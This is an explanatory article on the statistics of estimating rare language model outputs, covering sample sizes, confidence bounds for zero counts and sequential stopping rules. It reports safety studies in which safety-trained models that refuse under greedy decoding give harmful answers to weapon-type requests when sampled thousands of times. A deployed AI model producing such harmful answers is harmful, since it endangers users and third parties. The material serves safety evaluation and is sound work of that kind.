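# How many samples it takes to estimate rare language model outputs, and what to conclude when none appear

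## What is being estimated

A large language model writes its answers one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Answers to the same question therefore usually differ, and a million of them will include some that nobody would have predicted from the first hundred. A few of those may be harmful, such as instructions for a weapon from a model that nearly always refuses to give them. Estimating rare outputs means working out how often such answers occur. Developers and evaluators need this figure most, because they have to assess a model from thousands of test answers before the public asks it for billions.

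*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" 50 million times. About 2.39 in every 100,000 answers mentioned a goblin, or roughly one in 42,000. Someone who read the first 500 answers would very probably have seen no goblin.

The *query* is one fixed input to the model, with everything the model receives. That includes any system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's words; in this case there was none. An *output* is one sampled answer. The *behaviour* is the property of an output whose probability the evaluator wants, here mentioning a goblin. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour, here a line of code that looks for the string "goblin" in the lower-cased answer. An output that passes is a *hit*. The *hit probability*,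 written p, is the chance that one output sampled from the query is a hit. For a query x and a judge B that returns 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise,

p(x) = P(B(o) = 1), where o is one output sampled from the model given x.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity the elicitation probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk, with harm as the behaviour.

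The value of p depends on the whole setup, and small changes to the setup can change it. Xun and colleagues stopped every answer at 50 tokens. Longer answers could only have raised the goblin figure, because they would still include any goblin from the first 50 tokens. The system prompt can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which was concentrated under one optional system prompt, the "Nerdy" personality. Responses under that prompt made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The same question with and without the Nerdy prompt is therefore two queries, each with its own p.

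The meaning of p also depends on the judge. OpenAI found other creature words that had become tics, including "raccoon" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so counting every use of "frog" would not have measured the habit. Identifying harmful content usually requires a judge that considers meaning, often another language model. Angell and colleagues used one that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would define the behaviour more broadly, so p could only stay the same or rise.

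### Two sources of chance

A behaviour can be rare because few users send the queries that trigger it, or because the model seldom produces it even on those queries. Angell and colleagues treat inputs and outputs as two axes of safety evaluation, and object that existing work mostly explores the inputs, collecting many queries but sampling only one or a few outputs from each. The goblin data show both kinds of rarity. On the sandbagging question, p is 0.0000239. On a request about Godzilla and the characters of the video game *Freedom Planet*, it is 0.000791, about 33 times higher, but more than 99.9% of the model's answers still don't mention goblins.

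An evaluator can remove the second source by having the software always take the most probable token, a setting called temperature 0 or greedy decoding. Each query then has exactly one output, so p is 1 if that output is a hit and 0 if it isn't, and repeating the query returns the same text. Under this setting, hits can be rare only because the inputs that produce them are rare.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, work entirely in this setting. They generate random inputs from a formal recipe and estimate how often a chosen token is the model's top prediction. Their target probabilities range from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and they obtained the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each recipe. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language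 Models*, also decode greedily. They turn random vectors into token strings, use these as prompts, and estimate how often the answer becomes extremely long or repetitive. Their probability depends on the recipe for prompts as much as on the model, and they warn against reading it as a rate in deployment. So "a probability of one in a million" may be a chance over inputs in one paper and over outputs in another.

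Temperature 0 does not always remove the randomness in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 answers from one large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", all at temperature 0, included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because the server groups requests into batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size changes the order of some additions, which changes the rounding and occasionally the highest-scoring token. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 answers matched. An evaluator who queries a commercial service at temperature 0 may therefore be estimating a p strictly between 0 and 1 without knowing it.

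The single greedy answer is also weak evidence about p under ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A greedy test would have recorded nearly all of these requests as safe, although many had a small, non-zero p.

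### Counting hits

The plainest way to estimate p is direct sampling: draw k outputs from the query, let the judge mark each one, and count. If every draw has the same p and no draw affects another, the number of hits follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly h hits is

P(h hits) = C(k, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(k − h),

where C(k, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the k outputs are the hits. On average there are kp hits, and the natural estimate of p is the fraction h/k.

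With 1,000 sampled answers to the sandbagging question, the expected number of goblin hits is 0.024, and the chance of seeing none is 97.6%. With 100,000, the expected number is 2.39, but the count still varies a good deal from run to run. It is zero 9% of the time, one 22%, two 26%, three 21%, and four or more 22%. Two evaluators who each draw 100,000 answers could therefore report rates of 0 and 0.00005 without either making a mistake.

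The formula assumes that each output comes from a new run of the model. A server that stores an answer and returns it again breaks this assumption, because a thousand copies of one output carry only as much information as one sample. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) therefore checks that the outputs came from new runs before analyzing any failures.

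Because h/k varies between samples, evaluators often report a confidence bound with it or in its place. An upper 95% bound is computed from the sample by a method chosen so that, if many evaluators applied it to fresh samples, at least 95% of them would get a bound no smaller than the true p, whatever p is. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this definition to the statistician Jerzy Neyman and stresses that the 95% describes the procedure, since any single bound is either above p or below it.

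Suppose a large number of evaluators each draw 200,000 answers to the sandbagging question. About one in 120 of them will see no goblin. Those evaluators will apply the usual rule for a count of zero and report with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.000015. They will be wrong, because the true value is 0.0000239, but they can't tell this from their data. The method allows such errors in up to 5% of runs.

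Saying there is a 95% chance that p is below the bound requires a prior distribution as well as the samples, meaning an assumption about which values of p were plausible before anyone sampled. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the equivalent reading of a confidence interval among common errors. The guide also states that the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. For a language model, one of these assumptions is that the judge makes no mistakes.

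### Three aims

How many samples are enough depends on what the evaluator is trying to do with them, and the differences are large.

Someone who wants an example of the behaviour, to study it or to prove that it exists, needs only one hit and can stop sampling when it appears. This takes 1/p samples on average, or about 42,000 for the sandbagging goblin. Drawing up to 125,000 samples gives a 95% chance of finding a hit.

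A developer with a release rule may only need to show that p lies below some limit. The number of samples needed then depends more on the limit than on p. Showing at 95% confidence that p is under one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples without a hit, and the sandbagging question would pass that test 93% of the time. For a limit of one in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 samples without a hit. The true p is still only a quarter of that limit, but roughly half of all runs of that length would contain a goblin, and the evaluator would then have to keep sampling to show that p is below the limit.

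Measuring p takes far more samples than the other aims, because the precision depends on the number of hits. Xun and colleagues paired 20 queries with seven behaviours and kept the 108 of the 140 pairs that had at least 500 hits. With that many hits, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is below 5% of the estimate. For the sandbagging goblin, 500 hits take around 21 million samples, about 500 times the average number needed to find one.

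### Three targets

Deployed models receive many different queries, so an evaluator also has to decide whose hit probability to report. It may be that of one query, the average over a population of queries, or the largest value in a set, the *worst-query probability*. PosteriorBench includes three goblin queries:

| Query | Hit probability |
|---|---|
| what does "get sandbagged" mean? | 0.0000239 |
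| a 300-word review of *The Old Man and the Sea* | 0.000111 |
| Godzilla and the *Freedom Planet* characters | 0.000791 |

Their plain average is 0.00031 and their worst-query probability is 0.00079. The Godzilla request alone supplies 85% of the average.

The single-query value is the right one when the input is fixed, as with a request that many users send word for word. The average is the share of all the answers the model will give in traffic that will show the behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) estimates this kind of quantity by taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply, having the new model write a fresh one, and counting the failures.

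*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that set. A hit probability averaged over m test queries is likewise more uncertain when the evaluator uses it to draw conclusions about queries outside the test.

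The average also leaves out how the hits are spread across queries. Suppose one set has a million queries that each have p = 0.000001, and another has a million queries of which one has p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. Both averages are one in a million, and an evaluator who draws one output per query expects one hit from either set. But in the second set, anyone who finds the bad query can produce the behaviour at will. An evaluator can tell the two sets apart by sampling each query repeatedly. NIST gives a milder example from ordinary benchmarks. A group of models scored about 83% on two sets of questions, one on reading small tables and one on spotting invalid arguments, but their results on any given table question were more consistent between attempts.

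The worst-query probability captures that kind of concentration. Jones and colleagues use it as a measure of deployment risk, reasoning that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest hit probabilities. It needs to be reported with the number of queries, because adding queries to a set can raise its maximum but not lower it. The maximum over a hundred queries is, by itself, weak evidence about the maximum over a million.

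### Why one in a million matters

Let n be the deployment size, the number of queries the model will receive in use. If the average hit probability is p, the expected number of hits is n × p. For a million queries a day at p = 0.000001, the expected number is one hit a day.

With an expected count of one hit per day, the chance of at least one hit on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues, in a footnote on this example, treat the chance and the expected count as equal, which is a good approximation only when n × p is far below 1. Over a week, the expected count is seven and at least one hit is almost certain, since the chance of none is below one in a thousand.

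Large services handle well over a million queries a day. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At the 2025 volume, a behaviour with an average hit probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day, and one with a probability of one in a billion would occur two or three times. OpenAI says its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would produce about 12,500 occurrences a day at the same volume.

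## How many samples one query needs

### Finding one hit

A sampled output fails to show the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so k independent outputs all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one hit is the remainder:

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example with p = 0.01. One attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, although no single attempt is more effective than before. To get a chosen chance c of a hit, the evaluator solves the formula for k:

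k = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − c) / p.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For c = 95%, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, which gives the rule of about 3/p samples. A 50% chance of at least one hit takes 0.69/p samples, and a 99% chance takes 4.6/p. Drawing 1/p samples produces a hit about 63% of the time.

The same formula gives the smallest p that a fixed number of samples is likely to detect. With 100 samples, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if its p is about 0.03. With 10,000 samples, the evaluator has the same chance at a p of about 0.0003.

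### Measuring the probability

A single hit shows that p is not zero but says little about its size. Over many repetitions, the estimate h/k has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). Dividing by p gives the error as a fraction of the thing being measured:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(kp)) ≈ 1/√(kp).

The precision depends almost entirely on kp, the expected number of hits. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 expected hits, or 100/p samples, and halving the error to 5% requires four times as many. The estimate falls within one standard error of p only about two-thirds of the time, so to be within 10% of p in 95% of runs, the evaluator needs about 384 expected hits.

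Often the order of magnitude is enough. With eight expected hits, the count falls between 4 and 16 in about 95% of runs, which puts h/k within a factor of two of p. (Counts are whole numbers, so the figure wobbles: it is 94% with nine expected hits, and it stays above 95% only from about twelve.)

| Hit probability | 95% chance of a hit (3/p) | Within a factor of two (8/p) | 10% standard error (100/p) |
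|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 800 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 1 million |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 10 million |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 8 million | 100 million |

Some of these sample counts cost less than their size suggests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a cost of about $0.95 for 50 samples on each of 225 queries, including having a language model judge every output. At that price, a million short answers cost about $84. Safety benchmarks have hundreds of queries, and for each one with a hit probability of one in a million, a 95% chance of at least one hit would cost around $250 and a 10% standard error around $8,400.

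Opinion pollsters can use roughly the same sample size for every question because they fix the margin of error in percentage points. A sample of 600, for example, gives a margin of at most four points. McGrath and Burke (2024) show in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* how badly a fixed margin works when p is small. With 600 samples, the textbook 95% interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time if p is 0.1, 45% of the time if p is 0.001, and 5.8% of the time if p is 0.0001. At the two lower values, most samples contain no hits, and the interval then shrinks to the single point zero.

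With a much tighter fixed margin of 0.0004 and six million samples, the interval for p = 0.000001 runs from 0 to about 0.0004. It usually contains the true value, but its upper end is about 400 times that value, so the interval is too wide to be useful. McGrath and Burke therefore set the margin as a fraction of p and recommend fractions between 0.1 and 0.5. A 95% interval then requires about 384/p samples for a fraction of 0.1 and 15/p for a fraction of 0.5.

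Their formula requires a guess at p before sampling starts. An evaluator who guesses that p is one in 1,000 and plans for 100 hits will draw 100,000 samples. If p is really one in 100,000, those samples will contain about one hit.

### The interval around a count

After sampling, the evaluator needs an interval to report with h/k. The textbook choice, the Wald interval, is h/k plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 10 hits in 10,000 samples, it runs from 0.00038 to 0.0016. It assumes that chance errors are symmetrical, but they are skewed when the count is small. With one to three hits, the interval's lower end is below zero, which is impossible for a probability.

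The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works from the binomial distribution itself. For h hits, its two ends are the solutions of

P(h or more hits, if p = lower end) = 0.025,

P(h or fewer hits, if p = upper end) = 0.025.

The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which the probability of h or more hits is 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which the probability of h or fewer hits is 2.5%. Statistical software computes them as the 2.5% quantile of a Beta(h, k − h + 1) distribution and the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(h + 1, k − h) distribution. For 10 hits in 10,000 samples, the exact 95% interval is about 0.00048 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote but misprint the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the lower end, by writing the exponent as −4 instead of −3.

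For rare behaviours, the width of the interval relative to the estimate, h/k, depends only on the number of hits. The table gives both ends of the interval as multiples of h/k.

| Hits | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

One hit in 10,000 samples is thus compatible with any rate from one in 400,000 to about one in 1,800. The ends of that range differ by a factor of more than 200, which readers can't tell from a report that gives only "0.01%".

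"Exact" here means that the interval contains p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) compares the exact interval with shorter approximate ones, which contain p 95% of the time on average but less often for some values of p. The exact interval requires more samples. For p = 0.001 and a margin of 40% of p, McGrath and Burke calculate that it needs 34,000, while the Wilson interval needs 25,000. The Wilson interval is approximate, but it is much more reliable than Wald's at small counts. Either the exact or the Wilson interval is reasonable for describing a model, but the exact interval is better for supporting a claim that a model is safe enough to release, because its errors are on the cautious side. *Lumos* (2025), a paper on a system for certifying language model applications, notes that earlier certifiers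 also used Clopper and Pearson's method.

### Stopping when the hits arrive

All of this assumes that the evaluator chose k in advance. But choosing k well requires a rough idea of p, so evaluators may be tempted to keep sampling until the rare output appears.

Suppose the evaluator stops at the first hit, on the Nth sample, and reports 1/N. This estimate is too high on average:

average of 1/N = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

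At p = 0.001, the average estimate is 0.0069, about seven times the true value. Most runs come closer, and the median run stops at sample 693 and reports 0.0014. Lucky runs raise the average, since about one run in 100 finds its hit within the first ten samples and reports a probability of at least 10%. The bias matters in practice because people notice these runs. Someone who gets a shocking answer on the fifth try will naturally suspect that it happens often.

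The remedy is to wait for more hits and correct for the stopping rule. In inverse binomial sampling, which Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, trace to a 1945 paper by Haldane, the evaluator fixes a number of hits r, where r is at least 2, samples until the rth hit, and reports

(r − 1) / (N − 1).

When sampling stops at the r-th hit, the last of the N samples is a hit however rare hits are. Leaving it out gives (r − 1)/(N − 1), an unbiased estimate of the hit probability p. The simpler ratio r/N would be about 11% too high on average for r = 10 and small p. For r of 3 or more, the relative mean squared error of the unbiased estimate is below 1/(r − 2) for every p, so stopping at 102 hits keeps the typical relative error below 10%. Reaching r hits takes r/p samples on average, so 102 hits take almost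 the same number as the fixed budget of 100/p, but the evaluator no longer has to guess p first.

Ten hits are enough for a useful estimate of p, the probability that a sample is a hit. Mendo and Hernando prove that if the tenth hit comes on the Nth sample, an estimate of about 9.36/(N + 1) is within a factor of 1.88 of p with at least 95% confidence, whatever p is. No other estimate based on ten hits can guarantee a smaller factor at that confidence. For a query with p = 0.0001, getting ten hits takes 100,000 samples on average.

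Tighter guarantees need many more hits. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) proves that stopping when the number of hits exceeds

(1 + β) ln(2/δ) / ((1 + β) ln(1 + β) − β)

keeps the relative error below β with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 10% at 95% confidence, the formula gives 839 hits, more than twice the 384 from the normal approximation. The extra hits are the price of a proof that covers every value of p. *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) avoids much of this looseness by adding some randomness of its own. It replaces the sample count N with a random total whose distribution has a known shape and simply stretches in proportion to 1/p. The distribution of the relative error is then the same for every p, and the evaluator can compute it before starting.

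The weakness of all these methods is that nobody knows in advance how many samples they will take. Getting ten hits when p = 0.000001 takes ten million samples on average, and if p is zero the sampling never ends. Evaluators therefore need to set a maximum number of samples and plan what to report if they reach it.

### Stopping when the numbers look good

When a behaviour is rare, the estimate can look stable long before there are enough samples to detect it. Broadwater reports that failure rates in his tests stabilised after about 20 to 50 samples per query, and suggests stopping once the estimate settles. But his failure rates were several percent, averaged over many queries. For a single query with p = 0.0001, the running estimate will stay at zero for the first 50 samples 99.5% of the time.

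A rule based on the estimated standard error fails in the same way, because with no hits the estimated standard error is also zero. More generally, sampling can stop too early when the estimate and its estimated variance depend on each other (Wu and Kawai, 2025, *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods*). Rare events are close to the worst case, because missing a single hit distorts both.

The problem is harder to see when an evaluator has to show that p is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.001, and the evaluator plans to draw 3,000 samples and pass the model if there are no hits. One hit appears, so the evaluator continues to about 4,740 samples, where the ordinary 95% upper bound for one hit falls to 0.001. A second hit moves the target to about 6,300, a third to about 7,750 and a fourth to about 9,150. Each of these sample sizes would give a valid 5% test if the evaluator had chosen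 it at the start, but trying them in turn raises the error rate. If p is exactly 0.001, so that every pass is a mistake, an evaluator who is willing to try all five will pass the model about 12% of the time, and one who never gives up is certain to pass it eventually.

Checking more often makes this much worse. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models and checked the ranking at 200 points during the evaluation. Methods designed for a single check, with a nominal error rate of 5%, gave a wrong result in 30% to 51% of runs. With only one check, planned in advance, the same methods erred in less than 4% of runs.

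Often the simplest solution is to choose a larger sample size in advance and allow some hits. The goblin question from the previous section, with p = 0.0000239, has only an even chance of passing a limit of one in 10,000 when the test requires no hits in 30,000 samples. If the evaluator commits to about 105,000 samples and allows up to five hits, the goblin question passes 96% of the time, while a model whose true rate is at the limit is no more likely to pass than before.

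An evaluator who wants to check the results before sampling ends needs a bound that stays valid under repeated checks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual tool, a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated probability. Because the guarantee covers all sample sizes together, the evaluator can stop at any point and for any reason.

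One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted error among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the nth look an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), so the allowances add up to at most δ however many looks there are. With δ = 5%, the first look gets 3.04% and the second 0.76%. When combined with exact one-sided binomial bounds at sample sizes chosen in advance, this method requires few extra samples for rare events. Passing the limit of 0.001 at the first look takes about 3,500 samples without a hit, compared with 3,000 for an evaluator who looks only once.

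The choice of bound matters more than the spending schedule. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* itself uses bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, as does *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which samples one query repeatedly until it can place the rate of unacceptable answers above or below a limit. After n samples, the second method puts a margin of

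√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

on either side of the observed rate. For a limit of 0.001 and δ = 5%, this margin is still too wide to pass a model with no hits until about 3.4 million samples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every p, including values near one half where counts vary most, and it makes no use of the fact that rare events vary much less. The method is sound for limits of several percent, but it wastes nearly all its samples when the limit is one in 1,000.

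### What repeated sampling has found

Angell and colleagues, whose results for two models appeared in the previous section, ran the largest direct test of repeated sampling on harmful requests. They used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and collected more than 15 million answers from five models.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one hit in 10,000 |
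|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of samples, so repetition may not account for the whole increase. But with the temperature fixed at 1, the share of queries with a hit also rose steadily with the number of samples. Provided the judge is correct, the right-hand column is a lower limit on how many queries can produce a harmful answer, because 10,000 samples can miss rare ones. They include at least one harmful answer only 63% of the time for a query with p = 0.0001, and about 10% of the time for one with p = 0.00001.

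The order of the models also depended on k. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but after about 1,000 samples per query it had overtaken it. (The paper's sentence on this names "Llama-3.2-8B", which is not among the five models tested.)

Such a reversal can happen without any change in either model, because their curves can have different shapes. The expected share of queries with a hit is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the queries. Suppose model A has p = 0.01 on 20% of queries and zero on the rest, while model B has p = 0.0003 on 60% of queries and zero on the rest. After 100 samples per query, about 13% of A's queries have shown a hit, compared with about 2% of B's. After 10,000, the shares are 20% and 57%. But A's average hit probability is 11 times B's, so A would produce far more harmful answers in use. The share of queries with a hit measures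 how widespread a weakness is, so it should not be used to estimate how often harmful answers occur.

In a smaller experiment with a similar result, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each at temperature 0.8. A judge based on StrongREJECT's criteria found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. In their main benchmark, which also included the unchanged requests but took only one answer per request, the same judge had found no harmful answers from this model. A hundred samples reliably reveal harmful answers only when each sample has at least a few percent chance of being harmful, so for many of those 25 requests, harmful answers were probably not very rare.

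Broadwater's study compared three samples per query with 100, using 90 queries from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark built on risk categories from regulations and company policies. It tested GPT-4o and three open models, all at temperature 0. With three samples per query, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored almost the same, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100, the judge marked 19.5% of Gemma's answers and 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's as failures. These failures include incoherent answers and evasive ones that never clearly refuse. The rates for plainly harmful answers were 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

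Broadwater's figures show a large difference between models that the shallow scores missed. He concludes that shallow testing hides real differences, but the number of samples cannot explain the miss, because an average over three samples per query has the same expected value as an average over 100. Gemma scores about 0.88 on the 100-sample answers when they are scored like the shallow test, with half a point for an evasive answer. Its score in the shallow test was 0.978. Chance could plausibly move an average of 270 answers by two or three hundredths, but not by ten. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the judging or how the models were served.

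Broadwater found that taking more samples lowered the share of queries with no observed failures for all four models. But when a model fails several percent of the time, 270 answers are enough to reveal that it has a problem. Thousands or millions of samples become necessary for models like Olmo-3-7B, where 82% of the harmful requests produced no hit in 10,000 tries.

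## What to report for a query with no hits

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Olmo-3-7B, and for each of 257 of them, the judge found no harmful answer among 10,000 answers. Each of these 257 queries has a *zero count*. The fraction h/k is 0, but p may be greater than 0, because a run without hits can rule out only the larger values of p.

### The zero-count bound

The chance of a clean run, one with no hits, is (1 − p)^k, which falls as p rises. The *zero-count bound* at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability reaches 5%:

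(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For large k, this bound is very close to −ln(0.05)/k, or about 3/k. With 100 samples, the exact bound is 0.0295 and the approximation gives 0.03. Other confidence levels change only the constant in the approximation.

| Confidence | Bound for large k | Clean samples needed to show p is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3/k | 2,302 |
| 95% | 3.0/k | 2,995 |
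| 99% | 4.6/k | 4,603 |
| 99.9% | 6.9/k | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many samples, while lowering the limit from 0.001 to 0.0001 takes ten times as many.

Doctors know the approximation as the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to them in a 1983 medical journal article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to keyhole surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to about 25 patients, so a safety test that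 draws 25 outputs from a query and finds no hits can only bound the hit rate at about 12 in 100.

### Other limits for the same clean run

Other standard methods give different upper limits for the same data.

| Method | Limit, k = 100 | Limit, k = 10,000 | Large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% (zero-count bound) | 0.030 | 0.00030 | 3.0/k |
| Exact, upper end of two-sided 95% | 0.036 | 0.00037 | 3.7/k |
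| Wilson, one-sided 95% | 0.026 | 0.00027 | 2.7/k |
| Wilson, upper end of two-sided 95% | 0.037 | 0.00038 | 3.8/k |
| Uniform prior, 95% | 0.029 | 0.00030 | 3.0/k |
| Jeffreys prior, 95% | 0.019 | 0.00019 | 1.9/k |

Part of the spread comes from the difference between one-sided and two-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no hits, the lower end is 0, which can't be too high, so the upper end is a 97.5% limit. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, criticise the exact interval for being too long in this case. Many statistics packages return the two-sided interval by default, so an evaluator who wants 3/k may need to ask for the one-sided limit.

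The Wilson interval treats the number of hits as roughly normal, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p. The Wald interval uses h/k instead, which is why it shrinks to a point at zero. With no hits, Wilson's upper end solves

p = z × √(p(1 − p)/k), which gives p = z²/(k + z²),

where z is 1.96 for the two-sided interval and 1.645 for the one-sided limit. The one-sided version is slightly too optimistic, because a query with p exactly at the limit gives a clean run 6.7% of the time. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that the one-sided exact limit is the only popular method without a prior that leads to 3/k.

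The last two rows of the table are Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution over p, multiplies it by the probability of no hits in k samples, (1 − p)^k, and rescales the result into a posterior distribution. Under the uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The posterior is then a Beta(1, k + 1) distribution with mean 1/(k + 2), and its 95% limit is almost identical to the zero-count bound. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its posterior mean is 0.5/(k + 1), about half the mean under the uniform prior.

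The choice of prior matters so much when there are no hits because the result barely helps distinguish among values of p far below 1/k. In 10,000 samples, the chance of no hits is 99% if p is one in a million and 99.999% if p is one in a billion. The prior therefore largely determines how the posterior divides its weight among such values. Before sampling, the uniform prior gives a 0.0001% chance that p is below one in a million, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.06%. After 10,000 samples with no hits, those chances rise to 1% and 11%.

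Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, mainly because these intervals are short and accurate on average. They also note that both become much less accurate when p is very close to 0 or 1, and safety claims based on a clean run concern values of p close to 0. If p is just above the Jeffreys limit of 1.9/k, about 15% of runs will be clean, and in those runs the evaluator will report a limit below the true value.

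### For and against a prior

When a query has no hits, the zero-count upper bound on p keeps its guarantee without any prior. A satisfactory single estimate of p does require a prior, because classical methods don't offer one. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical treatment of zero counts and concluded that Bayesian statistics are necessary, which goes too far for someone who only needs an upper bound.

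A prior can also use existing knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for medical imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the paper uses a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. Updating on the 167 patients lowers the mean to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

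Much of that reduction comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. Before any patients were observed, the prior's 95% limit was already less than half of 1.8%. An evaluator could build a similar prior for a new language model from its predecessor's results, but the test is often meant to find out whether the new model behaves like the old one.

Priors designed to be neutral also have this problem. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, warns that the usual neutral priors distort results most when there are few events. Winkler and his co-authors object that the uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their weight on values of p above 0.5, even when everyone expects the event to be rare.

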